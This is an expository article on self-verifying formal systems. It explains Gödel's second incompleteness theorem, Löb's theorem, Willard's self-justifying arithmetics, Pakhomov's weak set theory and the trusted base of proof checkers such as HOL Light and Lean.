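# Trading expressive power for the ability of a system to verify itself

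## What does it mean for a system to verify itself?

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, precise enough that a machine can check whether a derivation follows the rules. Examples include Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers; ZFC, a set theory strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics; and the logics inside proof assistants, which are programs for writing proofs that a computer can check. A system verifies itself when it establishes something about its own reliability by its own means. For a theory of arithmetic, this usually means a proof, from the theory's own axioms, that the theory never derives a contradiction. For a proof checker or a compiler, it usually means a proof that the program meets its specification, and the tool itself may check or compile that proof.

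Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. People have still built systems that verify themselves in some sense, but each involves a trade-off. Some are arithmetics too weak for the theorem to apply. Others are programming languages in which every program halts, or proof checkers that prove a narrower claim about themselves or rely on an extra assumption. To judge what any of these systems achieves, one needs to know how the theorem works and which claims it applies to.

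### Proofs as numbers

The axioms of arithmetic are about numbers, so Gödel used a code to express claims about proofs as claims about numbers. For example, suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2. Using these as exponents of successive primes turns the formula 0=0 into 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a finite list of formulas, and the same method turns the list into a single number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the details of the code do not matter as long as a machine can convert expressions to numbers and back. Logicians write ⌜A⌝ for the code of a formula A.

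Under such a code, checking a proof is a calculation. One arithmetical formula holds of three numbers exactly when the third codes what modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B) yields from the formulas that the other two code. Similar formulas recognise axioms. Putting these together gives a formula Prf(x, y), which is true when x codes a proof, in the theory T, of the formula with code y. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) treats this relation quite literally as a proof-checking program, a function that returns 1 when the proof is correct. The provability predicate then takes one more step:

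Prov(y) is the formula ∃x Prf(x, y), "some number codes a proof of y".

Con(T) is the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0=1⌝), "no number codes a proof of 0=1".

The choice of 0=1 is a convenience, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including this one. Con(T) is the statement that, for every number n, n does not code a proof of 0=1, and a machine can check this for any particular n. Logicians call a sentence of this form a Π1 sentence. Checking numbers one by one will eventually find a proof of 0=1 if Con(T) is false, but no finite amount of checking can show that Con(T) is true, which requires a general argument.

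### Löb's theorem and the second incompleteness theorem

Write T ⊢ A for "T proves A", and □A as short for Prov(⌜A⌝). In 1955 Martin Löb listed three properties of the provability predicate, now called the derivability conditions. In the order that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them, they are:

- D1: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable.
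- D2: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). T proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens.
- D3: T ⊢ □A → □□A. T proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

D1 holds because a proof is a finite object. Given a proof of A, one can compute its code n, and T can confirm by calculation that n passes the check. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* proves D2 by joining a proof of A → B and a proof of A into one larger proof with B at its root, then showing by induction that the checker accepts the result. D3 takes the most work because it requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside T. Lawrence Paulson's *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) describes machine-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems that run to about 12,400 lines, nearly 340 of which are a single induction needed for D3. Paulson compares them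 with earlier machine-checked proofs by Shankar, O'Connor and Harrison, which covered only the first theorem.

Löb used the conditions to answer a natural question. For which sentences A can T prove "if A is provable, then A is true", that is, □A → A? This conditional is the reflection principle for A. It looks like a modest statement of self-trust, and one might expect a sensible theory to prove it for every A. Löb's theorem gives a much less generous answer:

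If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

T proves the reflection principle only for sentences it already proves. The proof uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, by which, for any property that the language of T can express, we can construct a sentence B such that T proves that B holds if and only if the code of B has the property. Suppose that T ⊢ □A → A.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B with T ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A).
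2. D1 and D2, applied to the left-to-right half of this equivalence, give T ⊢ □B → □(□B → A).
3. D2 splits the right-hand side: T ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A).
4. D3 supplies □□B whenever □B holds, so T ⊢ □B → □A.
5. With the assumption □A → A, this becomes T ⊢ □B → A.
6. By the equivalence in step 1, that is just what B amounts to, so T ⊢ B. Then D1 gives T ⊢ □B, and step 5 gives T ⊢ A.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose T ⊢ Con(T), which is T ⊢ ¬□(0=1). Then T ⊢ □(0=1) → 0=1, because T proves the negation of the premise. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ 0=1, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent and satisfies the three conditions, it does not prove Con(T).

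Gödel announced the first theorem, that such a theory leaves some arithmetical sentences undecided, at a conference in Königsberg on September 7, 1930. John von Neumann was in the audience, and on November 20 he wrote to Gödel with a "remarkable" corollary, that the theory cannot prove its own consistency. The first detailed proof of the corollary appeared only in 1939, in a book by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) points out in *Modal logic as a decision procedure for the PA provability predicate* that Peano arithmetic itself proves the conditional "if I am consistent, then my consistency is unprovable", with its own provability predicate in place of the "I".

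Whether a theory T can prove its own consistency depends on how the consistency sentence is worded. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser devised a provability predicate that counts a number as a proof of A only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬A. For a consistent theory, this predicate picks out exactly the usual theorems. Yet T easily proves that 0=1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. Some number k codes a proof that 0≠1. T can check one by one that no number up to k codes a proof of 0=1, and the existence of k disqualifies every larger candidate. This doesn't show that T is consistent, because the clause about smaller proofs would disqualify a larger proof of 0=1 even if one existed. The three derivability conditions are meant to exclude tricks of this sort, and Rosser's predicate does not satisfy all of them.

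The theorem also concerns only proof in T. Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent in 1936 using a principle of induction along an ordering much longer than that of the natural numbers. Peano arithmetic therefore does not prove Gentzen's principle.

### Four claims behind one phrase

The claim that a system has verified itself can mean that its logic is consistent, that its logic is sound, that the program implements the logic, or that the compiled binary behaves as its source code prescribes. Gödel's theorem restricts claims about consistency and soundness, but not claims about the program or the binary.

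**Consistency** means that the logic does not prove a contradiction. *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) shows exactly where Gödel's theorem begins to limit consistency proofs. It formalises a copy of higher-order logic, which quantifies over functions as well as objects, inside Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant built on much the same logic. Without an axiom of infinity, the copy is easy to prove consistent. It has a model with one individual and two truth values, in which every collection of functions is finite, and no contradiction can be true in a model. An axiom implying that there are infinitely many individuals rules out all the finite models. With that axiom and an axiom of choice, the copy can represent the core of Isabelle/HOL's own logic, so Gödel's theorem applies. To prove this stronger copy consistent, Benzmüller and Kirchner had to extend Isabelle/HOL with a large universe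 of sets.

**Soundness** means that everything the system proves is true, and it is a stronger property than consistency. Suppose we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. If the new theory were inconsistent, Peano arithmetic would refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. The new theory is therefore consistent, even though the added axiom is false. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, raise the same issue for the proof assistant Lean. Suppose a mathematician accepts, based on earlier work, that Lean is consistent, and then receives a Lean proof of some statement. Lean's consistency alone does not guarantee that the statement is true. For example, Lean can construct a model of ZFC plus the sentence "ZFC is inconsistent", which shows that a consistent theory can contain a falsehood about arithmetic.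 Bresolin and Mamino's result makes it feasible to translate Lean proofs about second-order arithmetic (numbers and sets of numbers) into set theory, where others can check them independently.

A consistent theory with basic arithmetic is sound for Π1 sentences, meaning that every Π1 sentence it proves is true. A false Π1 sentence has a counterexample, and even a weak arithmetic can prove by calculation that the counterexample holds, so a theory that also proved the sentence would be inconsistent. But a consistent theory can still prove other false sentences, such as a claim that a number of a certain kind exists when none does.

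Gödel's theorem restricts proofs of soundness even more tightly than proofs of consistency. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic defines truth for that language, so no single sentence of T can express that all T's theorems are true. The best available substitute is the list of reflection principles □A → A, one for each A. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only if it proves A itself. For example, Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of numbers, which typically grow enormous, always reach 0. The theorem is true, but Peano arithmetic does not prove it. Peano arithmetic therefore does not prove the conditional "if Peano arithmetic proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds" either.

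**Correct implementation** means that the program accepts exactly the proofs that the rules of the logic allow. For example, a small program that checks one use of modus ponens could take three formulas P, Q and R, and answer yes when Q is, symbol for symbol, the formula P → R. We can prove by induction on the length of formulas that it answers yes in exactly those cases. This proof doesn't depend on whether the logic is consistent, so a checker for an inconsistent logic can also be correct.

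Real checkers have failed in both ways. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison recalls that early versions of the HOL proof assistant had a faulty rule for defining constants, which is an error in the logic, and functions that failed to rename variables, which is an error in the code. To show why renaming matters, Harrison gives the example of a function that takes a truth value called x, ignores it, and returns a different variable, also called x but of an unspecified type. If the program then sets the unspecified type to truth values without renaming either variable, the two become the same variable, and the function returns its argument instead of always returning the same thing.

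Harrison also wrote that anyone who wants to prove the consistency of a proof checker needs a logic that goes beyond the checker's own. Paulson calls the remark potentially misleading, because it has encouraged the belief that nobody can verify a proof checker in its own logic. Paulson thinks a tool's builders should answer for its code and logicians for the underlying calculus, and that "Gödel's theorems have no relevance" to the code. The two views are compatible, since Harrison is writing about consistency and Paulson about code. Suppose a system T proves that a certain program accepts exactly the proofs of T. If T could also prove that the program never accepts a proof of 0=1, T would have proved Con(T). So a system can prove that its checker follows the rules and still be unable to prove that the checker will never accept a proof of 0=1.

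A proof that a logic is consistent does not rule out bugs in the program that implements it, as Lean's history shows. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents an independent checker for Lean, Mario Carneiro had shown the logic consistent relative to set theory with some additional axioms, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the proof-checking core of Lean 3 over its whole release history. For Lean 4, the developers extended the core for speed, adding built-in arithmetic on large numbers among other things, and introduced some soundness bugs into the code.

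**Correct compilation** means that the machine code does what the source code prescribes. A compiler for sums is a small example. It turns a number into an instruction to push that number onto a stack, and it turns a sum into the code for the left part, the code for the right part, and the instruction "add". The expression 2 + 3 becomes push 2, push 3, add. We must prove that, for every expression, running the compiled code puts the expression's value on top of the stack and leaves everything beneath it unchanged. This is immediate for a single number. For a sum, we assume the claim holds for the two parts, so their code leaves two values on the stack, and "add" replaces them with their total. This proof by induction can easily be formalized in Peano arithmetic, and the compiler could be written in the language it compiles. Realistic compilers need much longer proofs of the same general kind.

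### Three kinds of power

The "power" that a self-verifying system gives up can mean what the system can state, what it can prove, or what it can compute.

Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication, is complete and decidable, so a mechanical procedure can settle every sentence in its language. But addition alone is too weak to define the coding of proofs, so the theory has no sentence Con(T), in the usual sense, to prove.

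Robinson arithmetic has the same language as Peano arithmetic, so it can state everything that Peano arithmetic can, but it lacks the principle of induction. It proves every correct sum of particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but does not prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y. The self-verifying theories of the logician Dan Willard also give up deductive power. They can state that any two numbers have a product, but do not prove it.

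Computing power is a property of programming languages. A language in which every program must halt excludes the open-ended search that a general-purpose language permits, so it cannot express some computable functions. Proving power is different, because a theory can represent a computation without proving that it always finishes. For example, a program can take a starting number, run through its Goodstein sequence and count the steps down to 0. Goodstein's theorem implies that this program halts for every starting number, so the function it computes is total, meaning that it has a value for every input. Peano arithmetic can prove the result for each particular starting number, but it does not prove that the function is total.

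### The trusted base

A user has to rely on some things without proof, whatever a system proves about itself. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verification result to hold: the logic, the proof checker, the compiler that translated the checker, and the software and hardware it runs on. Harrison concedes that there is "no fully satisfactory answer" to a sceptic who doubts the programming language, the compiler, the operating system or the machine.

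Engineers can still make the base small. They can have a large proof assistant write out its proofs in full for a much simpler program to check, or they can place a small kernel inside the assistant and let only the kernel create theorems. With a kernel, the rest of the program can be large and intricate, because an error there can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem. HOL Light, the proof assistant that Harrison set out to verify, has a kernel of about 400 lines.

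A proof that those 400 lines implement the logic changes what is in the base. Users no longer have to trust the lines themselves, but they do have to trust the written specification of the logic, the mathematical model of the kernel's programming language, and the checker that accepted the proof, which may be HOL Light again.

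## How can a weak arithmetic prove its own consistency?

A proof that a kernel follows its rules leaves open whether the logic behind it is consistent. The most direct way to make a theory T prove its own consistency is to add the claim as an axiom. Adding Con(T) is not enough, because the result is a new theory with one more axiom, and Con(T) concerns only the old one. The axiom has to cover itself as well:

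There is no proof of 0=1 from the axioms of T together with this sentence.

Stephen Kleene described how to write, for any theory T whose axioms a machine can list, a sentence stating that T together with that same sentence is consistent. Adding this sentence to T usually makes the theory inconsistent. If T contains Peano arithmetic, the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, even if T was consistent. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, gives this as the reason most logicians have hesitated to use such sentences.

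Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, looked for theories weak enough to stay consistent when the axiom is added. He published the first of them in a 1993 conference paper and gave full proofs in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001). A self-verifying theory, which Willard also calls "self-justifying", must prove a sentence stating its own consistency and actually be consistent. Kleene's sentence gives a one-line proof, so most of the work is showing that the theory is consistent.

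### Arithmetic built on subtraction and division

In the usual language of arithmetic, + and × are function symbols, so writing x × y already assumes that the product exists. Willard's language has no symbol for either operation. Its seven basic functions never return a value larger than their largest input. They are subtraction (with 0 in place of any negative result), division (rounded down), predecessor, the maximum of two numbers, logarithm, root, and a count of the 1s among a number's last binary digits.

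Addition and multiplication become relations between three numbers. The relation Add(x, y, z), for x + y = z, holds when z ≥ x and z − x = y. If x and y are not 0, the relation Mult(x, y, z), for x × y = z, holds when

z ÷ x = y and (z − 1) ÷ x < y.

For example, 3 × 4 = 12 because 12 ÷ 3 is 4, while 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3. 13 fails the test because 13 ÷ 3 rounds down to 4, but 12 ÷ 3 is also 4. A separate clause deals with 0.

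The theory can now express statements about products without assuming that every product exists. Willard's theories neither prove nor assume ∀x ∀y ∃z Mult(x, y, z), the sentence stating that multiplication is a total function.

### The axioms

Willard's main construction starts from a theory A, such as Peano arithmetic, and produces a weaker theory called IS(A). It has four groups of axioms:

- The numeral axioms introduce a constant for every natural number and fix its value, with equations such as 2n − n = n.
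- The calculation axioms are a finite list. They allow IS(A) to work out the value of any basic function for particular numbers, and one of them states that any two numbers have a sum.
- The import axioms bring in theorems of A. For each Π1 sentence Φ of the new language, there is an axiom stating that if some number codes a proof in A of the translation of Φ, then Φ holds.
- The self-consistency axiom states that no number codes a proof of 0=1 from IS(A), including this axiom. It concerns only proofs of a restricted form, called semantic tableaux.

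IS(A) still proves so much because of its import axioms. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that x × y = y × x. In the new language, this theorem becomes "for all x, y and z, Mult(x, y, z) holds if and only if Mult(y, x, z) holds", which doesn't imply that any product exists. Peano arithmetic proves this version too, and some number p codes the proof. IS(A) can confirm by calculation that p codes such a proof, and the import axiom for the sentence then yields the sentence itself. The same steps work for every Π1 theorem of A.

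IS(A) uses import axioms instead of taking the Π1 theorems of A as axioms directly. Its self-consistency axiom has to describe what counts as an axiom of IS(A), and Willard needs a bounded calculation to settle that. A machine can recognise an import axiom by its shape, but finding out whether A proves a sentence can take an unlimited search.

The import axioms are reflection principles for A, not for IS(A). When Φ is 0=1, the import axiom implies that no number codes a proof of 0=1 in A. So if A is Peano arithmetic, IS(A) proves a translated form of the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic does not prove.

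*On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard, 2013) replaces the infinite list of import axioms with a finite one. For each Π1 theorem Ψ of A, the finite system proves a statement about the code of Ψ. Peano arithmetic can prove that this statement is equivalent to Ψ, but the finite system may be unable to.

### Tableaux and the self-referring axiom

To prove a claim with a semantic tableau, one writes the negation of the claim and breaks it and the axioms into parts. A sentence "P or Q" splits the tableau into two branches, one with P and one with Q. From "some number has property F" one may write F(u), where u is a new symbol. From "every number has property F" one may write F(t) for any term t built from constants and the symbols already on the branch. A branch closes when it contains both a sentence and its negation, and the tableau is a proof once every branch has closed.

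A Hilbert-style proof, unlike a tableau, builds up from axioms by modus ponens, so it can prove a lemma once and reuse it. The two methods prove the same theorems, but a tableau can be far longer because it cannot use lemmas. This is one reason Willard prefers to make the consistency statement an axiom, since a proof without modus ponens can draw on axioms but not on earlier theorems.

The self-consistency axiom has to refer to itself, and a fixed-point construction makes this possible. Let G(g) be the formula "no number codes a tableau proof of 0=1 from the other axioms plus the sentence that results from putting the number g into the formula with code g", and let n be the code of this formula. Putting n into the formula with code n gives G(n), so G(n) means that no number codes a tableau proof of 0=1 from the other axioms plus G(n) itself.

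### Why the new axiom does no damage

Willard proves by contradiction that IS(A) is consistent if the import axioms are true, that is, if A proves no false Π1 sentence. Every consistent extension of Peano arithmetic meets this condition.

Suppose IS(A) is inconsistent, and let y be the smallest number that codes a tableau proof of 0=1 from its axioms. Then y is the smallest counterexample to the self-consistency axiom, so the axiom is false but still holds for all numbers below y.

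We now follow the tableau from the top, choosing a path and values for the new symbols so that each sentence we meet is true of the numbers below y. Where the tableau splits on a true sentence "P or Q", at least one part is true, and we follow that branch. Where it introduces a symbol u for some number with a property, we give u a value with that property. If all the values stay below y, the path never contains both a sentence and its negation, so it never closes and the tableau is not a proof.

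The addition axiom needs special treatment because two numbers below y can have a sum above y. Willard does not require the axiom or its partly filled-in instances to be true, only the final instances, of the form u = s + t. The exempt sentences cannot close a branch, because in these tableaux only sentences with bounded quantifiers can appear together with their negations.

What remains is to show that the values do stay below y. Only the addition axiom can introduce a number larger than those already on the path, and a sum is at most twice the larger of the two numbers added. The whole tableau has to fit into the binary digits of y, of which there are about log₂ y. An axiom containing the numeral for K takes at least 2 log₂ K digits to write, so every such K is smaller than √y. Each new symbol also takes up several digits, so a path introduces fewer than ⅓ log₂ y of them. Even if every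 new symbol doubles the largest value so far, the values stay below

2^(⅓ log₂ y) × √y = y^(1/3) × y^(1/2) = y^(5/6),

which is less than y. This contradicts the assumption, so IS(A) is consistent.

This argument is made in ordinary mathematics, outside IS(A). IS(A) itself proves its consistency by citing the axiom, and how much such a proof is worth is a separate question.

### Doubling and squaring

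The bound on the values depends on slow growth. Willard illustrates the difference between addition and multiplication with two sequences that start from 2. Each term is the previous term added to itself in the first sequence and multiplied by itself in the second.

| Steps | Repeated doubling | Repeated squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 2^1024 (309 decimal digits) |
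| n | 2^(n+1) | 2^(2^n) |

Suppose each step in a proof takes 100 binary digits to write down. Ten steps then take 1,000 digits, so their code is a number below 2^1000. Starting from 2, ten doublings reach only 2,048, but ten squarings reach 2^1024, which is larger than the code. The code for twenty steps is below 2^2000, while twenty squarings reach 2^1,048,576.

If IS(A) recognised multiplication as total, the values on a path could therefore exceed y. The self-consistency axiom is guaranteed to hold only below y, so the argument for safety would fail. Willard later proved that this version of IS(A) is in fact inconsistent whenever A extends Peano arithmetic.

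Gödel's argument uses the same growth. Proofs are coded as numbers, so a theory can reason about long proofs only if it can show that large numbers exist. Once it has shown that 2^1024 exists, the numbers below that include the code of every proof of up to 1,024 binary digits. Twenty squarings extend this to proofs of more than a million digits, although the twenty steps take only 2,000 digits to write. A short proof can therefore establish that codes exist for much longer proofs, including proofs that contain copies of it and check it line by line. Ten doublings, by contrast, are enough only for proofs of about eleven digits.

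The derivability condition D2 needs this room because it depends on joining two proofs into one. Hilbert-style proofs can be joined by writing one after the other, and the code of the result is roughly the product of the two codes. For example, writing 34 after 12 gives 1,234, which is 12 × 100 + 34. A theory that recognises multiplication as total can show that the combined proof exists. For tableaux, however, Willard notes that the combined proof can be more than exponentially longer than the separate proofs.

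IS(A) proves that each particular number exists, including 2^1024. The proof can use the numeral for that number, or start from 2 and double it 1,023 times. But IS(A) lacks short proofs for very large numbers. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, concedes this for numbers such as 2^(2^100), which has about 10^30 binary digits.

### Is diagonalisation the missing step?

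Willard uses diagonalisation, the construction of self-referring sentences, to form the self-consistency axiom of his theories. This contradicts the common explanation that the theories escape Gödel's theorem because they cannot carry out diagonalisation without a total multiplication.

One could reply that the logician constructs that axiom from outside, and that the theory only receives it. But Willard also shows that the weak theory can prove a fixed-point equivalence for itself. He constructs a sentence Θ that amounts to "there is no proof of this sentence", and proves that the theory derives

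Θ ↔ ∀y ¬Prf(⌜Θ⌝, y).

The theory only has to prove that Θ is the unique result of a certain substitution. Peano arithmetic proves this Π1 fact, so the weak theory can prove it too. Willard's result applies even to theories that do not prove that every number has a successor.

Gödel's argument needs a sentence like Θ and the three derivability conditions. IS(A) has such a sentence, and it satisfies D1 because it can check any particular proof by calculation. If it also satisfied D2 and D3, it could not both be consistent and prove its own consistency, so at least one of those two conditions must fail. Both concern combining proofs or building longer proofs from them.

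### Giving up addition to cover Hilbert-style proofs

The self-consistency axiom of IS(A) rules out only tableau proofs of 0=1. To rule out Hilbert-style proofs, Willard also drops the axiom that any two numbers have a sum. The resulting theory, ISREF(A), does not even prove that every number has a successor.

In return, ISREF(A) has a stronger set of self-consistency axioms, one for each sentence Ψ. Under the axiom for Ψ, if a Hilbert-style proof from ISREF(A) establishes Ψ and contains no numeral above i, then Ψ is true when its variables range only over the numbers from 0 to i. Since 0=1 is false in every range, these axioms imply that ISREF(A) has no Hilbert-style proof of 0=1.

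The argument that ISREF(A) is consistent is much shorter than the one for IS(A). If one of the self-consistency axioms were false, there would be a smallest i for which some proof p has no numeral above i but has a conclusion that is false in the range from 0 to i. The rules of logic never lead from truths to a falsehood, so p would have to use an axiom that is false in this range.

The false axiom cannot be a numeral, calculation or import axiom. These are all true Π1 sentences, and their functions never give values outside the range, so they remain true when we discard all the larger numbers. It must therefore be a self-consistency axiom. But if a self-consistency axiom fails in the range from 0 to i, it has a counterexample of the same sort with a bound smaller than i, which contradicts the choice of i. So all the axioms are true, and ISREF(A) is consistent.

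The argument uses the numbers from 0 to i as a small model of the axioms in p. An axiom that every number has a successor would be false in every such model, because i has no successor there.

### A theory with no consistency axiom

The self-consistency axioms are artificial because Willard designed them to let a theory prove its own consistency. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) presents a theory that proves its own Hilbert-style consistency from axioms that do not refer to proofs.

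The theory is about sets, arranged in levels. Level V₀ is the empty set, and each later level is the set of all subsets of the level before it. The levels from V₀ to V₅ have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members, and V₆ has 2^65,536. Numbers are also sets. The number 0 is the empty set, and every other number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is {0, 1, 2}.

Pakhomov begins with a theory called H, which has three kinds of axiom:

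- Extensionality: sets with the same members are equal.
- Separation: for any set and any property that the language can express, the members of the set with that property form a set.
- An axiom defining a function V̄, which takes each set to the lowest level that contains all its members.

These axioms do not require ever larger sets to exist. H has no axiom of pairing, union or power set, and the level V₁, which contains only the empty set, is a model of it. Pakhomov's main theory, H<ω, adds one axiom for each natural number n, stating that n exists.

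Any finite selection of these axioms has a finite model. If the largest number in the selection is n, level Vₙ₊₁ satisfies all of it. For example, if the selection goes up to "3 exists", the 16 sets in V₄ are enough. But the largest number in a finite level has no successor there, as 3 has none in V₄. H<ω therefore does not prove that every number has a successor, since a proof would use only finitely many axioms and its conclusion would have to hold in one of these levels. H<ω as a whole has only infinite models, because it requires every natural number to exist.

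H<ω avoids a strong version of Gödel's theorem because every finite set of its axioms has a finite model. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1985 that a consistent theory cannot prove its own Hilbert-style consistency if a machine can list its axioms and the theory interprets Robinson arithmetic. One theory interprets another if some translation of the second theory's language into the first's turns all the second theory's axioms into theorems of the first. Robinson arithmetic has finitely many axioms and only infinite models. If H<ω interpreted it, the proofs of the translated axioms would use only finitely many axioms of H<ω. A finite model of those axioms would then give a finite model of Robinson arithmetic, which is impossible.

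The finite models also supply the idea for the consistency proof. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. All of them would hold in some level, where no contradiction can be true. This reasoning is hard to carry out inside such a weak theory because the levels grow so fast. If one level has k members, the next has 2^k, so the size of Vₙ is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with n.

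Pakhomov first works in elementary arithmetic, a fragment of Peano arithmetic that proves 2^x is defined for every x and restricts induction to properties that a bounded search can check. This theory does not prove that a tower of height p exists for every p, but it proves that if the tower for p exists, then p does not code a proof of a contradiction from H<ω. The code of a proof is at least twice as large as any n whose existence the proof assumes, so the tower is large enough to build the finite model.

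In the set theory, the extra condition holds automatically. A number p is a set there, and V̄(p) is the level Vₚ, whose size is the tower for p. So if a number p that might code a contradiction exists, so do enough sets to build the model that rules it out. Pakhomov turns this into a general theorem about a version of H with higher-order logic. If elementary arithmetic proves a Π1 sentence for all numbers that have towers, the higher-order version proves the sentence for all its numbers.

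The argument needs some adjustment for H itself, because sets near the top of the universe may lack the larger sets that ordinary constructions require. For example, two sets may have no Cartesian product, the set of all pairs with one member from each. Pakhomov avoids this problem by representing a large number as the sum of two smaller ones. H can then prove the consistency of H<ω without any of the axioms about particular numbers. Since H<ω contains H, H<ω proves its own consistency. The result depends little on how one codes proofs as numbers.

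H<ω also supports diagonalisation, because it interprets R, a theory even weaker than Robinson arithmetic that consists mainly of facts about particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5. R proves the diagonal lemma, so H<ω must also fail one of the derivability conditions. R and H<ω can each interpret the other, and every finite part of either theory has a finite model. But Pakhomov knows of no proof that R can establish its own consistency, and does not expect one for any natural way of stating that consistency.

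## Where exactly does self-proved consistency become impossible?

Willard's theory IS(A) proves that addition is total, but its consistency claim covers only tableau proofs. The consistency claim of ISREF(A) covers Hilbert-style proofs, but the theory does not prove that every number has a successor. In telephone calls in April 1994, the logician Robert Solovay described to Willard a theorem that rules out every natural combination of these two strengths.

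In *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020), Willard sorts theories by the functions they recognise as total and by the proof method their consistency claim covers. One method is a tableau that may also use the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", as an axiom for any sentence φ. The impossibility results come from Pudlák, Solovay, Willard, and Adamowicz and Zbierski (*On Herbrand consistency in weak arithmetic*, 2001).

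In the table, "possible" means that some consistent theory of the given kind proves its own consistency for the given kind of proof. A dagger marks results that hold only for natural axiomatisations.

| Functions recognised as total | Hilbert-style proofs | Tableau proofs | Tableau proofs with excluded middle as axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Possible: Willard, Pakhomov | Possible: Willard | Possible: follows from Willard's argument for Hilbert-style proofs |
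| Successor | Impossible†: Solovay | Possible: Willard | Impossible†: Willard |
| Successor and addition | Impossible†: Solovay | Possible: Willard | Impossible†: Willard |
| Successor, addition and multiplication | Impossible: Pudlák | Impossible†: Adamowicz and Zbierski, Willard | Impossible†: Willard |

The whole first row is possible because the consistency argument for ISREF(A) requires only rules that never derive a falsehood from truths, and tableau rules have this property with or without excluded middle. If only successor is total, a system can safely assert its own tableau consistency for the same reason as IS(A), since repeatedly adding 1 produces large numbers even more slowly than doubling.

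For Solovay's theorem and the excluded-middle column, "natural" means that the theory proves the usual laws of addition and multiplication, such as x + y = y + x. For tableau proofs in the bottom row, the wording of the induction axioms also matters.

### Cuts and Pudlák's theorem

Robinson arithmetic (Q) has no induction, and *Finding the limit of incompleteness I* (2019) points out that it does not even prove that addition is associative. Pudlák's theorem still covers Q and every theory that interprets it, even though Gödel's argument relies on general facts about long sequences of symbols that seem out of reach for such a weak theory. The proof gets around this by ignoring some of the numbers.

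We call a number x good if (y + z) + x = y + (z + x) for all y and z. Q proves that 0 is good, and that x + 1 is good whenever x is. Induction would then show that all numbers are good. Q lacks induction, but it can still prove that any particular number is good, by going up from 0 one step at a time. Q also proves that the sum of two good numbers is good. We can therefore restrict addition to the good numbers, where it is associative.

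A property is a definable cut if the theory proves that 0 has it, that x + 1 has it whenever x does, and that every number below one that has it also has it. Every ordinary natural number belongs to such a cut, but a theory without full induction may be unable to prove that the cut contains all numbers.

Visser's *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* (2026) gives a modern version of Pudlák's argument. This version uses S¹₂, Samuel Buss's theory corresponding to polynomial-time computation, which is strong enough to carry out Gödel's reasoning naturally.

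1. Q defines a cut in which all the axioms of S¹₂ hold.
2. Suppose Q proves Con(Q). Then Q also proves that no number in the cut codes a proof of 0=1.
3. The numbers in the cut therefore satisfy both S¹₂ and Con(Q), so Q interprets S¹₂ + Con(Q).
4. By Gödel's theorem, any theory that interprets S¹₂ together with its own consistency statement is inconsistent. But Q is consistent, so it does not prove Con(Q).

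Pudlák's result also applies to consistency claims restricted to a cut. According to Willard, no consistent extension of Q proves, for any of its cuts, that no number in the cut codes a Hilbert-style proof of 0=1. However, Pudlák showed that essentially every theory with finitely many axioms proves, for some cut, that no number in the cut codes a tableau proof of 0=1 from the theory's axioms.

### An older proof for Q

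Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson had already proved in 1976 that Q does not prove its own consistency. Their method is different and shows concretely what can go wrong without induction. A toy theory with only two sentences, ⊥ (a falsehood) and ⊥ → ⊥, illustrates the problem. Its only axiom is ⊥ → ⊥, and its only rule is modus ponens. The theory is consistent because deriving ⊥ from that axiom would require already having derived ⊥.

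Bezboruah and Shepherdson constructed a model of PA⁻, a theory with the usual algebraic laws but no induction. In this model, some "number" codes a list that begins with infinitely many copies of ⊥ → ⊥ and ends with infinitely many copies of ⊥. The copies of ⊥, like the negative integers, have no first member, so each one follows by modus ponens from an earlier ⊥ and a copy of ⊥ → ⊥. The list meets every condition for being a proof of ⊥, so PA⁻ does not prove that the toy theory is consistent.

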